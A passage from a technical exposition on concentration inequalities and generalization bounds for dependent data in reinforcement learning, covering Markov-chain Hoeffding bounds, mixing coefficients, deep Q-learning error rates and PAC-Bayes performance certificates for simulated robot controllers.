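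Each loss has a range of 1, but each surprise has a range of 10, so the factor is 10² = 100 instead of 19. The factor is looser because it uses the range of the surprises, even though their variance is only 10² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75, which is exactly 19/4.

To bound this range, Glynn and Ormoneit assume that, whatever state the chain starts in, its state m steps later behaves like a draw from one common distribution with probability at least α. For the robot, m = 1 and α = 0.1. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) extends the approach from single numbers to vectors.

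Moulos (2020), in *A Hoeffding Inequality for Finite State Markov Chains*, assumes only that the chain has finitely many states and can get from any state to any other. The factor is the square of the largest expected hitting time, which is the average number of steps to reach one state from another. Changing the starting state can't change the total expected loss by more than the largest expected hitting time, because the chain from the new state reaches the old one within that many steps on average and then continues in the same way. For the robot, the hitting time is 1/0.05 = 20, so the factor is 400.

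| Inequality | Main condition | Factor | 95% error, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Stationary start, λ < 1 | 19 | 0.059 |
| Glynn and Ormoneit | Common distribution after m steps | 100 | 0.137 |
| Moulos | Finite chain, all states connected | 400 | 0.272 |

Moulos measures error from the expected average for the actual start, which equals L only if the start is stationary. The method also covers periodic chains. A robot that moves left or right with equal probability on a ring of 20 cells alternates between odd and even cells, so its λ is 1. Its largest hitting time is 100 steps, which gives a factor of 10,000. For a loss that doesn't change over time, the improved version by Fan and colleagues gives a factor of about 40. On a ring of 40 cells, that factor rises to 161, which shows how the size of the state space can affect the bound through mixing.

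All these conditions can fail for well-behaved physical systems. Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition*, discuss a chain on the numbers from 0 to 1. Each step divides the current number by 10 and adds a random choice from 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, which inserts a random digit right after the decimal point. The stationary distribution is uniform. But a chain that starts at a rational number only visits rational numbers, which have probability zero under the uniform distribution, so the total variation distance between the chain's distribution and the stationary one stays at 1.

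For a loss that varies smoothly with the state, this hardly matters, because two chains that receive the same digits get ten times closer at every step. Chen and colleagues therefore compare distributions using only the kinds of function the loss could be. If the loss equals the state, changing the starting point can change the expected total of all later losses by at most 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/9. The range of a surprise is then at most 10/9 and the factor is about 1.23, so 10,000 steps give the same bound as 8,100 independent draws.

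### Many predictors, but only one policy

The union bound works on a single chain as long as the candidates do not affect the chain. Suppose the robot carries a camera and a developer wants to choose among 1,000 classifiers that detect whether a person is in view. The classifiers only label the images, so the developer can test them all on the same record. For an error of 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 40,300 steps if λ = 0.9, compared with the 2,120 independent samples in the first section.

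For infinite classes, including neural networks, Truong replaces ln K with a measure of how well the class can fit random labels. The bound also has two terms that are larger when mixing is slower, and both shrink like 1/√n as n increases.

Chen and colleagues also give a bound for empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the predictor with the lowest measured loss. Their bound contains no ln K or other measure of the size of the predictor class. In the proof, they apply an inequality for a fixed predictor to the predictor chosen from the same data, which is not valid in general. They assume the loss is strongly convex in the predictor's parameters, which might justify this step, but they don't use that assumption there.

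Policies are different because each one changes where the robot goes and so induces its own chain, with its own stationary distribution and λ. Testing 1,000 policies directly requires 1,000 runs of about 40,300 steps, or 40 million steps in total. This assumes that λ is at most 0.9 for every policy. A policy with a λ of 0.99 needs a run ten times as long.

Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning papers often assume fast mixing under every policy. They point out that many standard test environments are deterministic robot simulations, which violate the usual form of this assumption when the policy is also deterministic.

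### Few long trajectories or many short ones

An operator limited to 10,000 steps can use them for one long run or many short ones. Suppose every run starts in a clear aisle. In the table, each short run counts as one sample, and the inequality of Fan and colleagues is applied to the long run.

| Runs | Steps per run | Expected average loss | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.174 | 0.043 |
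| 100 | 100 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.4995 | 0.065 |

The 1,000 short runs have the narrowest margin, but they estimate the wrong quantity if the operator wants the long-run loss of 0.5. They are the right choice if the robot's real task lasts ten steps. The margin for 100 runs is wide because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how little averages over 100 steps vary.

The same choice arises when the records come from another policy. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, study states with many variables, of which only a few matter. They assume that the target policy's expected return is a sum of smooth curves, one for each relevant variable. With N trajectories of T steps, d variables and d₀ relevant ones, the error is at most of order

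d₀ B ln(max(NT, d)) / √(NT),

where B is the number of simple functions used to approximate each curve and grows no faster than (NT)^(1/5). Irrelevant variables add almost nothing, since d appears only inside the logarithm.

The bound depends on the total number of steps NT, so even with a single trajectory it can shrink toward zero as that trajectory gets longer. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an earlier guarantee for sparse problems, which required a minimum number of independent trajectories. Under that guarantee, longer trajectories reduced the error but could not make the probability of failure arbitrarily small.

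Their result requires two conditions that a longer run can't guarantee. First, the influence of the past must fade exponentially, and the slower it fades, the fewer effective samples a run contains. Second, as in the earlier bounds for recorded data, the behaviour policy must cover the situations and actions that matter for the target policy. More trajectories improve coverage only if their starting points lead to places that a single run would never reach, as in the divided warehouse.

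Zhao and colleagues tested the method with 20 to 50 trajectories of 20 to 40 steps and 100 variables. Its error generally fell as the number of trajectories or steps increased. An earlier method that did not exploit sparsity sometimes failed badly. In a second test, a simulated pole-balancing task with 80 variables, the earlier method's root-mean-square error reached 358 in one setting, although the true value was 33.5. Every setting of the first test used at least 20 trajectories, so these simulations do not check the claim about a single long run.

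Dependence can reduce accuracy by less than the factor of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). In *Policy evaluation from a single path*, Duan and Wainwright (2022) estimated the expected discounted return from every state using one trajectory, and compared this with estimates from independent transitions. When their class of functions contained the true answer, the two methods had almost the same error once the sample was large enough, even for a slowly mixing chain. The remaining errors in this case behave like the surprises above, which have mean zero given the past and so do not accumulate through correlation. When the class did not contain the true answer, the single trajectory gave larger errors, and slower mixing made them worse.

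## Fitting a value function to dependent transitions

Developers can also use a long record of one policy to find a better one. Fitted Q-iteration does this by estimating the value of each action in each state, and deep Q-learning is its best-known neural-network version. Both learn by regression on recorded transitions, so we again need to know how much a bound for independent samples has to change when the samples come from a trajectory.

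### Learning values by repeated regression

Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected discounted return of a robot that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. A robot that knows Q\* only has to pick the action with the highest value in each state. Q\* satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The right-hand side turns any function Q into a new function TQ, and T is called the Bellman operator.

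Fitted Q-iteration starts from some function Q₀, often zero. It gives each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) the target y = r + γ max Q₀(s′, a′). For a given s and a, the targets average to (TQ₀)(s, a), so a least-squares fit to them gives an estimate Q₁ of TQ₀. The developer then computes new targets from Q₁ and repeats the regression. On the slippery floor, the first regression estimates which moves reach the dock immediately, the second estimates which moves lead to those, and so on.

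Deep Q-learning fits a neural network while the robot is still acting. It stores recent transitions in a replay buffer. At each update, it draws a random minibatch from the buffer and moves the network slightly towards targets computed with an older copy of the network. Many analyses treat the minibatch as independent samples because the draw was random.

Shuffling the transitions does not change their average loss over the buffer. For the robot whose aisle is clear or blocked, losses k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. In a buffer of 10,000 consecutive steps, the losses at two different steps drawn at random therefore have an average correlation of about 18/10,000. The variance of the average loss over n different steps drawn at random is then about 1 + 0.0018(n − 1) times its value for independent samples. This factor is 1.23 for a minibatch of 128 and 19 for the whole buffer, which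 matches the factor found for a single trajectory.

One small minibatch from a large buffer is thus almost as good as an independent sample. But training draws from the same buffer many times, and repeated draws add no information beyond what the buffer contains. If the aisle was blocked in 52 per cent of the recorded steps, it will be blocked in 52 per cent of the minibatch steps on average, however long training continues.

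### Blocks that are almost independent

The standard way to handle such data comes from Bin Yu's 1994 paper *Rates of convergence for empirical processes of stationary mixing sequences* and uses the β-mixing coefficient β(k). This coefficient is the largest change that knowing the past can make to the probability of any event at least k steps ahead, averaged over all possible pasts. For the robot's aisle, β(k) = ½ · 0.9^k.

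Cut a record of n steps into 2m blocks of b steps and drop every second block. Each remaining block is now separated from the next by b steps, so it is nearly independent of the ones before it. Replacing the m remaining blocks with truly independent blocks of the same kind changes the probability of any event by at most (m − 1)β(b). Each block's average loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

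P(|L̂ − L| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²) + (m − 1)β(b),

where L̂ is the average over the remaining blocks.

The block length has to balance the two terms, because longer blocks reduce the mixing term but leave fewer samples. With 10,000 steps of the aisle and blocks of 40, the mixing term alone is 0.92, which makes the bound useless. Blocks of 80 reduce it to 0.007 and leave 62 blocks, which give an error bound of 0.176 with 95 per cent confidence. The inequality for Markov chains gave 0.059 on the same data, so blocking is about three times looser here. However, blocking allows any theorem about independent samples, including those for infinite classes, to be applied to the blocks.

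If β(k) shrinks exponentially, the block length only needs to grow like ln n, and the effective sample size is of order n/ln n. If β(k) shrinks only like a power of k (algebraic mixing), the block length must grow like a power of n, leaving far fewer blocks.

### Learning control from one path

In *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007) proved what they believed to be the first finite-sample bound for learning a good policy in a continuous state space from a single trajectory generated by another policy. They had in mind industrial control, where engineers record data from a plant running under its existing controller and take it back to the laboratory.

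The algorithm of Antos and colleagues evaluates a policy, switches to the policy that picks the action rated highest in that evaluation, and repeats. To evaluate a policy π, it looks for a function Q close to its own target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). The average squared difference between the two is a biased loss, because its expectation is the squared error we want to minimize plus the variance of the target, which depends on Q. Minimizing this loss would therefore favour functions that vary too little from state to state. They add a second function to the loss to cancel the variance. Fitted Q-iteration avoids the problem because it computes its targets from the previous function, so their variance is the same for every candidate Q.

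When β(k) shrinks exponentially, the error bound falls like 1/N^(1/4) for a trajectory of N steps, down to a limit set by how well the function class suits the problem. Halving the part of the bound above that limit takes 16 times as much data. Under algebraic mixing, the bound falls only with the logarithm of N.

The algorithm uses the same trajectory in every round, so later policies depend on the data used to evaluate them. The bound still applies because it holds for all functions in the class at once, and reusing the data loosens it by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The measure of the class's richness has to account for policies as well as values. Antos and colleagues base it on the regions where one candidate function exceeds another, since these determine which action the next policy takes. For functions that are linear in their parameters, this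 measure equals the number of parameters.

### Deep Q-learning under τ-mixing

In *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of analysis to neural networks and replay buffers. They measure dependence with the τ-mixing coefficient τ(k), the average Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the state k steps ahead given the past and its unconditional distribution. τ(k) resembles β(k), but it compares the expected values of functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, rather than the probabilities of all events.

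For the earlier chain that inserts a random digit after the decimal point, β(k) never shrinks, while τ(k) is at most 10^(−k). On a bounded state space, exponential β-mixing implies exponential τ-mixing.

To get from the trajectory to the minibatch, Halgryn and colleagues require a sampler that keeps the transitions in order and never picks one twice. Two samples k places apart in the minibatch are then at least k steps apart in the trajectory, so their dependence is no stronger than τ(k). Drawing transitions without replacement and then sorting them by time satisfies the condition. The order does not affect the loss, so the sorting is needed only for the proof.

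Standard deep Q-learning draws with replacement, so neighbouring samples may be the same transition, in which case their dependence does not decay. With 128 draws from a buffer of 100,000, the chance of at least one repeat is about 8 per cent. A rare repeat has little effect on an average, but the mixing condition must hold for every pair.

The main theorem compares the optimal values with those of the policy learned after J rounds, averaged over a chosen distribution of states and actions. With n samples per round, the error is at most

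C φ √A (ln³n / n)^(s/(2s+2d)) / (1 − γ)² + 4γ^(J+1) R_max / (1 − γ)².

Here C is an unspecified constant, R_max is the largest reward and φ measures how well the data cover the states and actions that other policies would reach. The smoothness s is roughly the number of derivatives of TQ. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of quantities TQ depends on, which may be far smaller than the number of sensor readings. If TQ is a chain of simpler functions, s and d describe the one that is hardest to estimate.

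The second term is the error from stopping after J rounds. With γ = 0.9, it falls below 1 per cent of the largest possible value after 78 rounds. The first term is the statistical error. Its rate for independent samples is n^(−s/(2s+d)), so dependence doubles the d in the exponent. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the statistical error when s = 2, ignoring logarithms.

| Intrinsic dimension d | Independent samples | τ-mixing samples |
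|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 4,096 times |

The factor √A arises because the network has a separate output function for each action. With s = 2 and d = 4, doubling the number of actions requires eight times as much data for the same bound.

In practice the bound is vacuous. With s = 2 and d = 4, the factor containing n is 0.98 for a minibatch of 128 and 0.37 for a million samples. At γ = 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies that factor by 10,000. Even if C and φ were 1, the bound for a minibatch of 128 and two actions would be about 14,000, but discounted rewards of at most 1 can add up to no more than 100.

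### Measuring dependence in three environments

Halgryn and colleagues measured dependence in three standard test environments: CartPole, where a cart balances a pole; FrozenLake, a slippery grid like the robot's floor; and LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land. For each recorded step, they found the 20 most similar steps and collected the outcomes k steps later. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance between these outcomes and all outcomes at the same lag. Their estimate of dependence is the largest such distance, minus the result of the same calculation with the outcomes randomly permuted.

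Halgryn and colleagues first recorded trajectories of trained policies that no longer changed or explored. Dependence was clear at short lags in all three environments. It then fell quickly in FrozenLake and LunarLander, roughly as exponential mixing predicts, but much more slowly in CartPole, so the exponential model is doubtful there. Within minibatches, however, dependence fell roughly exponentially in all three, which they take as support for their assumption.

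The minibatch result is weaker evidence than it looks. The sampler takes blocks of 42 consecutive transitions with gaps of 2 between them, so a minibatch of 128 spans 134 steps and skips only six. Skipping so few steps can't explain why dependence in CartPole falls so much faster in minibatches than in trajectories. A more likely reason is that the minibatches come from training, when the policy is still exploring and short episodes often restart the pole.

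The estimator also pulls the curve towards zero. At lag 88 only 40 outcomes remain, so the 20 neighbours are half of the group they are compared with. At lag 107 the two groups coincide, so the estimate is exactly zero. Halgryn and colleagues note this cut-off. They ran each experiment only once, and they measured only dependence, so the experiments do not test whether the learning error falls at the slower rate.

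### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that one fixed policy produced the data and that the trajectory is stationary. Deep Q-learning violates these assumptions by design. In the experiments, the share of random actions fell from about 100 per cent to 5 per cent during training, so old and new transitions in the buffer came from very different policies. The theorem also treats the function that supplies the targets as fixed before the minibatch is drawn, although that function was trained partly on earlier minibatches from the same buffer. Antos and colleagues dealt with this reuse explicitly.

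A second assumption is that the regression noise, the difference between a target and its expected value, is independent of the state and action. This is false on a slippery floor, where a slip beside the dock changes the target a lot and a slip in a far corner hardly changes it. The assumption holds trivially in CartPole, where the present state and action determine the next state, so there is no noise.

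The third assumption, closure under the Bellman operator, is harder to satisfy in CartPole. It requires TQ to have the assumed smoothness for every network Q in the class. But the maximum over actions creates a kink wherever the best action changes, and the networks are piecewise linear. Random transitions can average these kinks away, whereas deterministic ones preserve them. If the smoothness s is therefore only 1, halving the error with d = 4 takes 1,024 times as much data under the new bound and 64 times as much under the bound for independent samples.

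The last assumption, concentrability, is that φ is finite. It is a coverage condition like those for recorded data, but it must hold for every policy that arises during learning. Antos and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they expect to hold in systems with noisy transitions. Like the earlier coverage constants, φ can grow with the number of actions A, so the bound can grow faster than √A.

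### Is the slower exponent real?

A smaller effective sample size cannot explain the slower rate, although Halgryn and colleagues attribute the rate to it. They calculate that exponential τ-mixing leaves an effective sample size of order n/ln n, and a logarithmic factor cannot change the exponent in the rate.

The change comes from another step, the concentration inequality for dependent data. Let K be the number of networks needed to approximate all the others in the class, so that ln K measures the richness of the class. A larger class approximates TQ better, and the squared approximation error is of order (ln K)^(−2s/d). For independent samples, the squared estimation error is of order ln K/n, and setting the two equal gives an error of n^(−s/(2s+d)). The concentration inequality that Halgryn and colleagues use for τ-mixing data has a tail that falls like exp(−t/c), whereas Hoeffding's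 falls like exp(−t²/c). A union bound over K networks then requires a deviation t proportional to ln K instead of its square root, so the squared estimation error becomes (ln K)²/n. Setting this equal to the squared approximation error gives an error of n^(−s/(2s+2d)).

For exponentially β-mixing data, a blocking argument shows that the slower exponent is an artifact of the proof. A developer could keep one transition in every c ln n, for a large enough constant c, and discard the rest. The remaining transitions are independent apart from a negligible mixing term, so the theorem for independent samples applies to these n/(c ln n) transitions and gives the faster exponent. Using all the data should not be worse than using a fraction of it. Data that are only τ-mixing need a different argument, and whether the slower exponent can be avoided for them is still open.

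The square also makes the factor √A doubtful. With a separate function for each action, ln K is proportional to A, so the squared error should contain a factor of A², and the error a factor of A. Choosing the network size with A in mind would reduce the factor in the error to A^(s/(s+d)), which is the cube root of A when s = 2 and d = 4. Doubling the number of actions would then require four times as much data for the same error.

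Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, also find that exponential mixing gives the same rate as independent samples, up to logarithmic factors. They bound the generalization gap using an imagined game in which, each round, a player chooses a probability distribution over predictors. The player's score is the predictors' loss on the next data point minus their expected loss. The player may use only data that are at least d steps old, where d is now a delay. The new data point is then almost independent of the choice, so the player's average score stays close to zero.

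The generalization gap of any learning algorithm equals this average cost, with its sign reversed, plus the player's average regret, which is how much more the player paid than the algorithm's final choice would have. To limit the regret, d copies of a standard strategy take turns, so that each copy sees every d-th data point. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

regret/n + φ_d + √(2d ln(1/δ)/n),

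where φ_d limits how far the expected loss can still depend on data from d steps earlier. For K predictors, a suitable strategy has an average regret of at most √(2d ln K/n). With 10,000 steps of the robot's aisle and a delay of 30, a single fixed predictor has a one-sided margin of 0.155.

Under exponential mixing, a delay of order ln n is enough. The condition on φ_d is weaker than β-mixing because it concerns only the loss. If a slow drift in the environment changes the loss by at most 0.01, then φ_d is at most 0.01, even if the drift never fades.

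### When dependence costs almost nothing

These bounds are still looser than those for independent samples by a factor that depends on the mixing time. In regression, this factor can disappear. For example, let X be 1 when the robot's aisle is clear and −1 when it is blocked, and let each measurement be Y = θX + W, where W is noise with variance 1, drawn independently at each step. The least-squares estimate of θ is the average of XY, which equals θ plus the average of XW. Although X changes slowly, the products XW are uncorrelated because the noise is independent. The variance of the estimate from n measurements is therefore 1/n, the same as for independent samples.

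Now suppose the true relation is Y = θX + 1 + W, but the developer fits a line without a constant. The error of the estimate then also contains the average of X, whose variance is about 19/n. The total variance is about 20/n, so dependence matters again because the model omits the constant.

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, prove a general version of the favourable case. They assume that the function class contains the true function and that the noise has mean zero given the past. After a burn-in (a minimum number of samples), the error then falls as fast as it would for independent samples. One round of fitted Q-iteration satisfies the noise condition if its target function is fixed in advance, even when transitions are random, as on a slippery floor.

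In Ziemann and Tu's proof, dependence matters only for a one-sided requirement that any function far from the truth on average must also have a noticeable error on the recorded states. Slow mixing means that a longer record is needed, but once the record is long enough, the probability that this requirement fails shrinks exponentially. Errors must also not be concentrated in rare states, so Ziemann and Tu limit the ratio of an error's average fourth power to the square of its average second power. For a finite set of states, this ratio is at most 1 divided by the smallest state probability.

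For smooth functions, their rate is n^(−s/(2s+d)), but the result requires d < 2s, which narrowly excludes the case s = 2 and d = 4. With s = 3 and d = 4, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data, compared with 25 times under the bound of Halgryn and colleagues. But the burn-in can be long. For a system that mixes like the robot's aisle, the explicit condition for s = 3 and d = 4 requires more than 200 million steps, even if its other constants are 1.

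*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) gives a much shorter burn-in for classes with a fixed number of parameters. If blocks of k steps are nearly independent, the number of blocks, n/k, must be on the order of the number of parameters plus ln(1/δ). With 30 parameters and blocks of 80 steps, the burn-in is about 2,600 steps, ignoring constants. After that, the leading error term is proportional to a variance times the number of parameters.

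Ziemann and Tu also cite a 2020 lower bound by Nagaraj and colleagues, which shows that if the class may not contain the true function, no method can avoid the loss of effective sample size in the worst case, even for linear regression. For value functions, Duan and Wainwright found that adding up several recorded rewards before relying on the fitted function is a partial remedy. In simulations with a slowly mixing chain and a poorly fitting class, 5-step and 10-step targets gave substantially smaller errors than one-step targets. When the class fitted well or the chain mixed quickly, the number of steps made little difference.

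## A performance certificate for a trained robot controller

Bounds like the one for deep Q-learning describe how errors shrink with more data, but they are far too loose to judge a particular robot. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) wanted a figure that a developer could use, so in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* they compute a lower limit on a trained controller's expected return, which they call a certificate. Their method combines a concentration inequality for Markov chains with a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which replaces the union bound over policies.

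### A penalty instead of a union bound

In a PAC-Bayes bound, the learner outputs a probability distribution ρ over policies, called the posterior, instead of a single policy. The bound limits the average gap of policies drawn from ρ. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes another distribution μ, the prior. The penalty for choosing ρ after seeing the data is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior,

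KL(ρ‖μ) = Σ ρ(π) ln(ρ(π)/μ(π)).

Suppose the prior gives K policies equal probability. A posterior that puts all its weight on one policy has a divergence of ln K, the same term the union bound produces. A posterior spread evenly over half the policies has a divergence of ln 2. The penalty is therefore small when many policies do about equally well, and it can be finite even for infinite classes.

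The proof depends on an inequality called the change of measure. For any function f of the policy,

E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ‖μ) + ln E_μ[exp(f)].

To prove the inequality, we move the divergence to the left side, which becomes the average over ρ of ln(μ exp(f)/ρ). The logarithm is concave, so this average is at most the logarithm of the average of μ exp(f)/ρ, which is ln Σ μ exp(f). The expectation on the right involves only the prior, so a concentration inequality for one fixed policy at a time is enough to bound it. The result holds for every ρ, including one chosen after looking at the data.

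A poor prior makes the bound looser but does not invalidate it. Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed the benefit of this on the mountain car task. They centred a prior on the value function from the original task, collected 100 short trajectories from a changed task, and gave the prior whatever weight minimized their bound. When the car's acceleration had doubled, the prior was still useful and received full weight. The error was 1.03, compared with 2.35 for an estimate from the new data alone. When the rewards were very different, the prior received a weight of only 0.06 and the error was 0.07, compared with 2.38 for an ordinary Bayesian estimate, which always gives the prior full weight.

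### McDiarmid's inequality for Markov chains

McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, extends Hoeffding's from sums to other functions. Let f depend on independent variables X₁, …, X_N, and suppose that changing Xᵢ alone changes f by at most cᵢ. Then

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²).

When f is a sum, cᵢ is the range of Xᵢ, which gives Hoeffding's inequality. The proof conditions on the variables one at a time. Each step changes the conditional expectation of f by an amount with mean zero and a range of at most cᵢ, so Hoeffding's lemma applies.

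In a Markov chain, changing one state also changes the distribution of later states, so a single change can have a larger effect. Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, limits this effect by cutting the chain into blocks. Let t(ε) be the number of steps after which the chain's distributions from any two starting states differ by at most ε in total variation distance. Each block has at most t(ε) steps. Now run two copies of the chain that differ in one block. They may also differ throughout the next block, but random draws can be matched so that they differ in the following blocks with probability at most ε, ε² and so on. One changed block therefore counts as at most

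1 + 1 + ε + ε² + … = (2 − ε)/(1 − ε)

blocks. Paulin's version of McDiarmid's inequality replaces Σcᵢ² with τΣcᵢ², where τ is the smallest value of t(ε)((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))² over all ε.

Zitouni and colleagues call τ the mixing time, but it is larger than the usual mixing time in steps. Paulin shows that τ is at most 9 times the usual mixing time, and about 4 times when the chain approaches its stationary distribution abruptly. Even for independent variables, τ is 4. For the robot's aisle, the usual mixing time is 7 steps and τ is about 59. The inequality of Fan and colleagues gave a factor of 19 for the same chain, but it covers only sums and requires the chain to start close to its stationary distribution.

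### The bound

Let V̂(π) be the average discounted return over n episodes, with rewards between 0 and R_max. Changing the reward at step h of one episode changes V̂ by at most γ^(h−1) R_max/n. For long episodes, the sum of the squares of these limits over all steps and episodes is

C = n · (R_max²/n²) · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = R_max² / (n(1 − γ²)).

For a fixed policy π, let Δ = V̂(π) − V(π). Paulin's result bounds the moment generating function E[exp(sΔ)] by exp(s²Cτ/8). This is the bound from Hoeffding's lemma with Cτ in place of the squared range.

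The obvious next step is to apply the change of measure to f = sΔ. But the best s depends on the divergence of the posterior, which the developer knows only after seeing the data, and the proof requires s to be fixed beforehand. Zitouni and colleagues therefore use f = Δ²/(Cτ). A variable with the moment generating function above satisfies E[exp(Δ²/(Cτ))] ≤ √2. By Markov's inequality, the average of exp(Δ²/(Cτ)) over the prior is at most √2/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The change of measure then limits the average of Δ² over any posterior. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares,

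E_ρ[V(π)] ≥ E_ρ[V̂(π)] − √( R_max² τ (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ)) / (n(1 − γ²)) ).

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, 100 episodes, τ = 10, a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05, the term under the root is 10 × 8.34/1.99 = 41.9, so the margin is about 6.5 on a return of at most 100. A version from October 2025 had 2n in the denominator and ln(2/δ) in the numerator, which would give a margin of 4.7. The final proof uses a constant of one half "for simplicity", and replacing it with 0.9 reduces the margin to 5.1.

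The formula does not include the number of actions, so it works for continuous actions such as motor torques. Actions affect it only through τ and the divergence, which tends to grow with the number of network weights that training has to change.

### Why bounds on the Bellman error scale worse

Milani Fard and colleagues approached the problem through the Bellman error, which for a value function V is the difference between V(s) and the expected value of r + γV(s′). Small Bellman errors can add up to a large error in V. If r + γV(s′) exceeds V(s) by 0.01 on average in every state and γ = 0.99, V is too low by 0.01/(1 − γ) = 1 everywhere. Milani Fard and colleagues therefore divide the average squared Bellman error by (1 − γ)² in their bound.

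This division also magnifies the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n. The number of samples needed to keep the magnified error below a fixed limit is therefore proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which equals 100 million for γ = 0.99. Zitouni and colleagues bound the returns directly, so the corresponding factor is 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50.

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because Milani Fard and colleagues count transitions, while Zitouni and colleagues count episodes, each of which has 500 transitions in their experiments. The older bound also covers more, since it limits a value function's average error over many states, while the newer one limits only the error in the average return from the start.

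### Whole episodes need no mixing time

If the episodes are independent, a developer can ignore what happens inside them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2026, gives a PAC-Bayes bound for n independent trajectories whose main term is √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) for returns between 0 and 1. Discounted returns can reach R_max/(1 − γ), so the margin becomes

(R_max/(1 − γ)) √( (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

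In the example above, this is 20.0, about three times the margin of Zitouni and colleagues. Without the logarithmic terms, the two margins are equal when

τ = (1 + γ)/(2(1 − γ)),

which is 99.5 for γ = 0.99.

| τ | Margin from steps | Margin from whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| 90 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 | 64.7 | 20.0 |

The step-based bound is better only when the chain's mixing time is several times shorter than the effective horizon of 100 steps. If the usual mixing time is 10 steps, τ may be about 40 to 90, and at 90 the advantage has almost disappeared. However, the whole-episode formula has a slightly favourable constant. If both bounds used the proof of Zitouni and colleagues, they would be equal at τ = 199.

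In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) certified robot controllers using only independence between whole environments. An environment might be an arrangement of obstacles or an object to grasp, and a policy's cost in each one is between 0 and 1. Because each environment includes all the randomness, a simulator can score every policy on the same environments, as with Ng and Jordan's scenarios. The method needs neither importance weights nor a mixing time.

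Their bound limits the KL divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are the measured cost and the expected cost. When costs are low, this gives a tighter limit on the expected cost than the square-root form does. For example, if the measured cost is 0.05 and the divergence is at most 0.02, the expected cost is at most 0.106, compared with 0.15 from the square-root form.

With 1,000 simulated environments, Majumdar and colleagues guaranteed that a ground robot would avoid collisions in 87.9 per cent of new environments on average. With 2,000 objects, they guaranteed a grasping success rate of 70.6 per cent. For a small drone, the guarantee was 88.6 per cent, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 trials are too few to confirm it, because Hoeffding's one-sided margin for that many trials is 27 percentage points.

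### Four simulated robots

Zitouni and colleagues built their bound into a training algorithm called PB-SAC and tested it on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. In each task, a robot with a different body learns to move forward. PB-SAC extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value. The posterior is a normal distribution centred on the current weights of the action network, with an initial standard deviation of 0.01.

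Training lasts a million steps. Every 20,000 steps, the program runs the current policy for 100 new episodes of 500 steps each and splits the episodes into two parts. It adjusts the posterior using the first part and computes the certificate from the second, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. Between these updates, it sometimes explores by drawing several policies from the posterior and using the one whose action has the highest estimated value.

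The baselines were ordinary SAC and PBAC, a method that uses PAC-Bayes bounds to encourage exploration. PB-SAC performed about as well as SAC on all four tasks, and PBAC did worse than both. On a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, the kind of problem PBAC was designed for, PB-SAC eventually outperformed the other two.

Zitouni and colleagues publish the certificates only as curves. They report that the HalfCheetah certificate became informative within 100,000 steps, and that the gap between measured and certified returns narrowed during training in all four tasks and widened when performance fluctuated. But their formula has no term for the variance of the returns. The number of episodes is fixed, and the formula uses the highest mixing-time estimate so far, which never falls. The gap can therefore narrow only if the divergence between posterior and prior shrinks.

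In another test on HalfCheetah, Zitouni and colleagues fixed τ at values from 1 to 1,000. Larger values gave lower certificates, as expected, but they still found the certificates meaningful at 1,000. With 100 episodes, δ = 0.1 and zero divergence, the formula gives a margin of 1.2 R_max for τ = 1 and 36.5 R_max for τ = 1,000. The second margin is more than a third of the largest possible return, so the certificate is informative only for a policy with high returns. τ = 1 is too low for any chain, since τ is 4 even for independent data. The margin is proportional to R_max, which the published settings do not include.

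### Estimating the mixing time

The certificate is valid only if τ is not too low. Zitouni and colleagues estimate τ from the autocorrelation of the rewards, which measures how similar rewards a given number of steps apart tend to be. They acknowledge that an underestimate makes the certificate overconfident, so they start with a high value, check the estimate against the autocorrelation of other measurements of the robot's state, and keep the highest estimate so far. An overestimate only makes the certificate looser.

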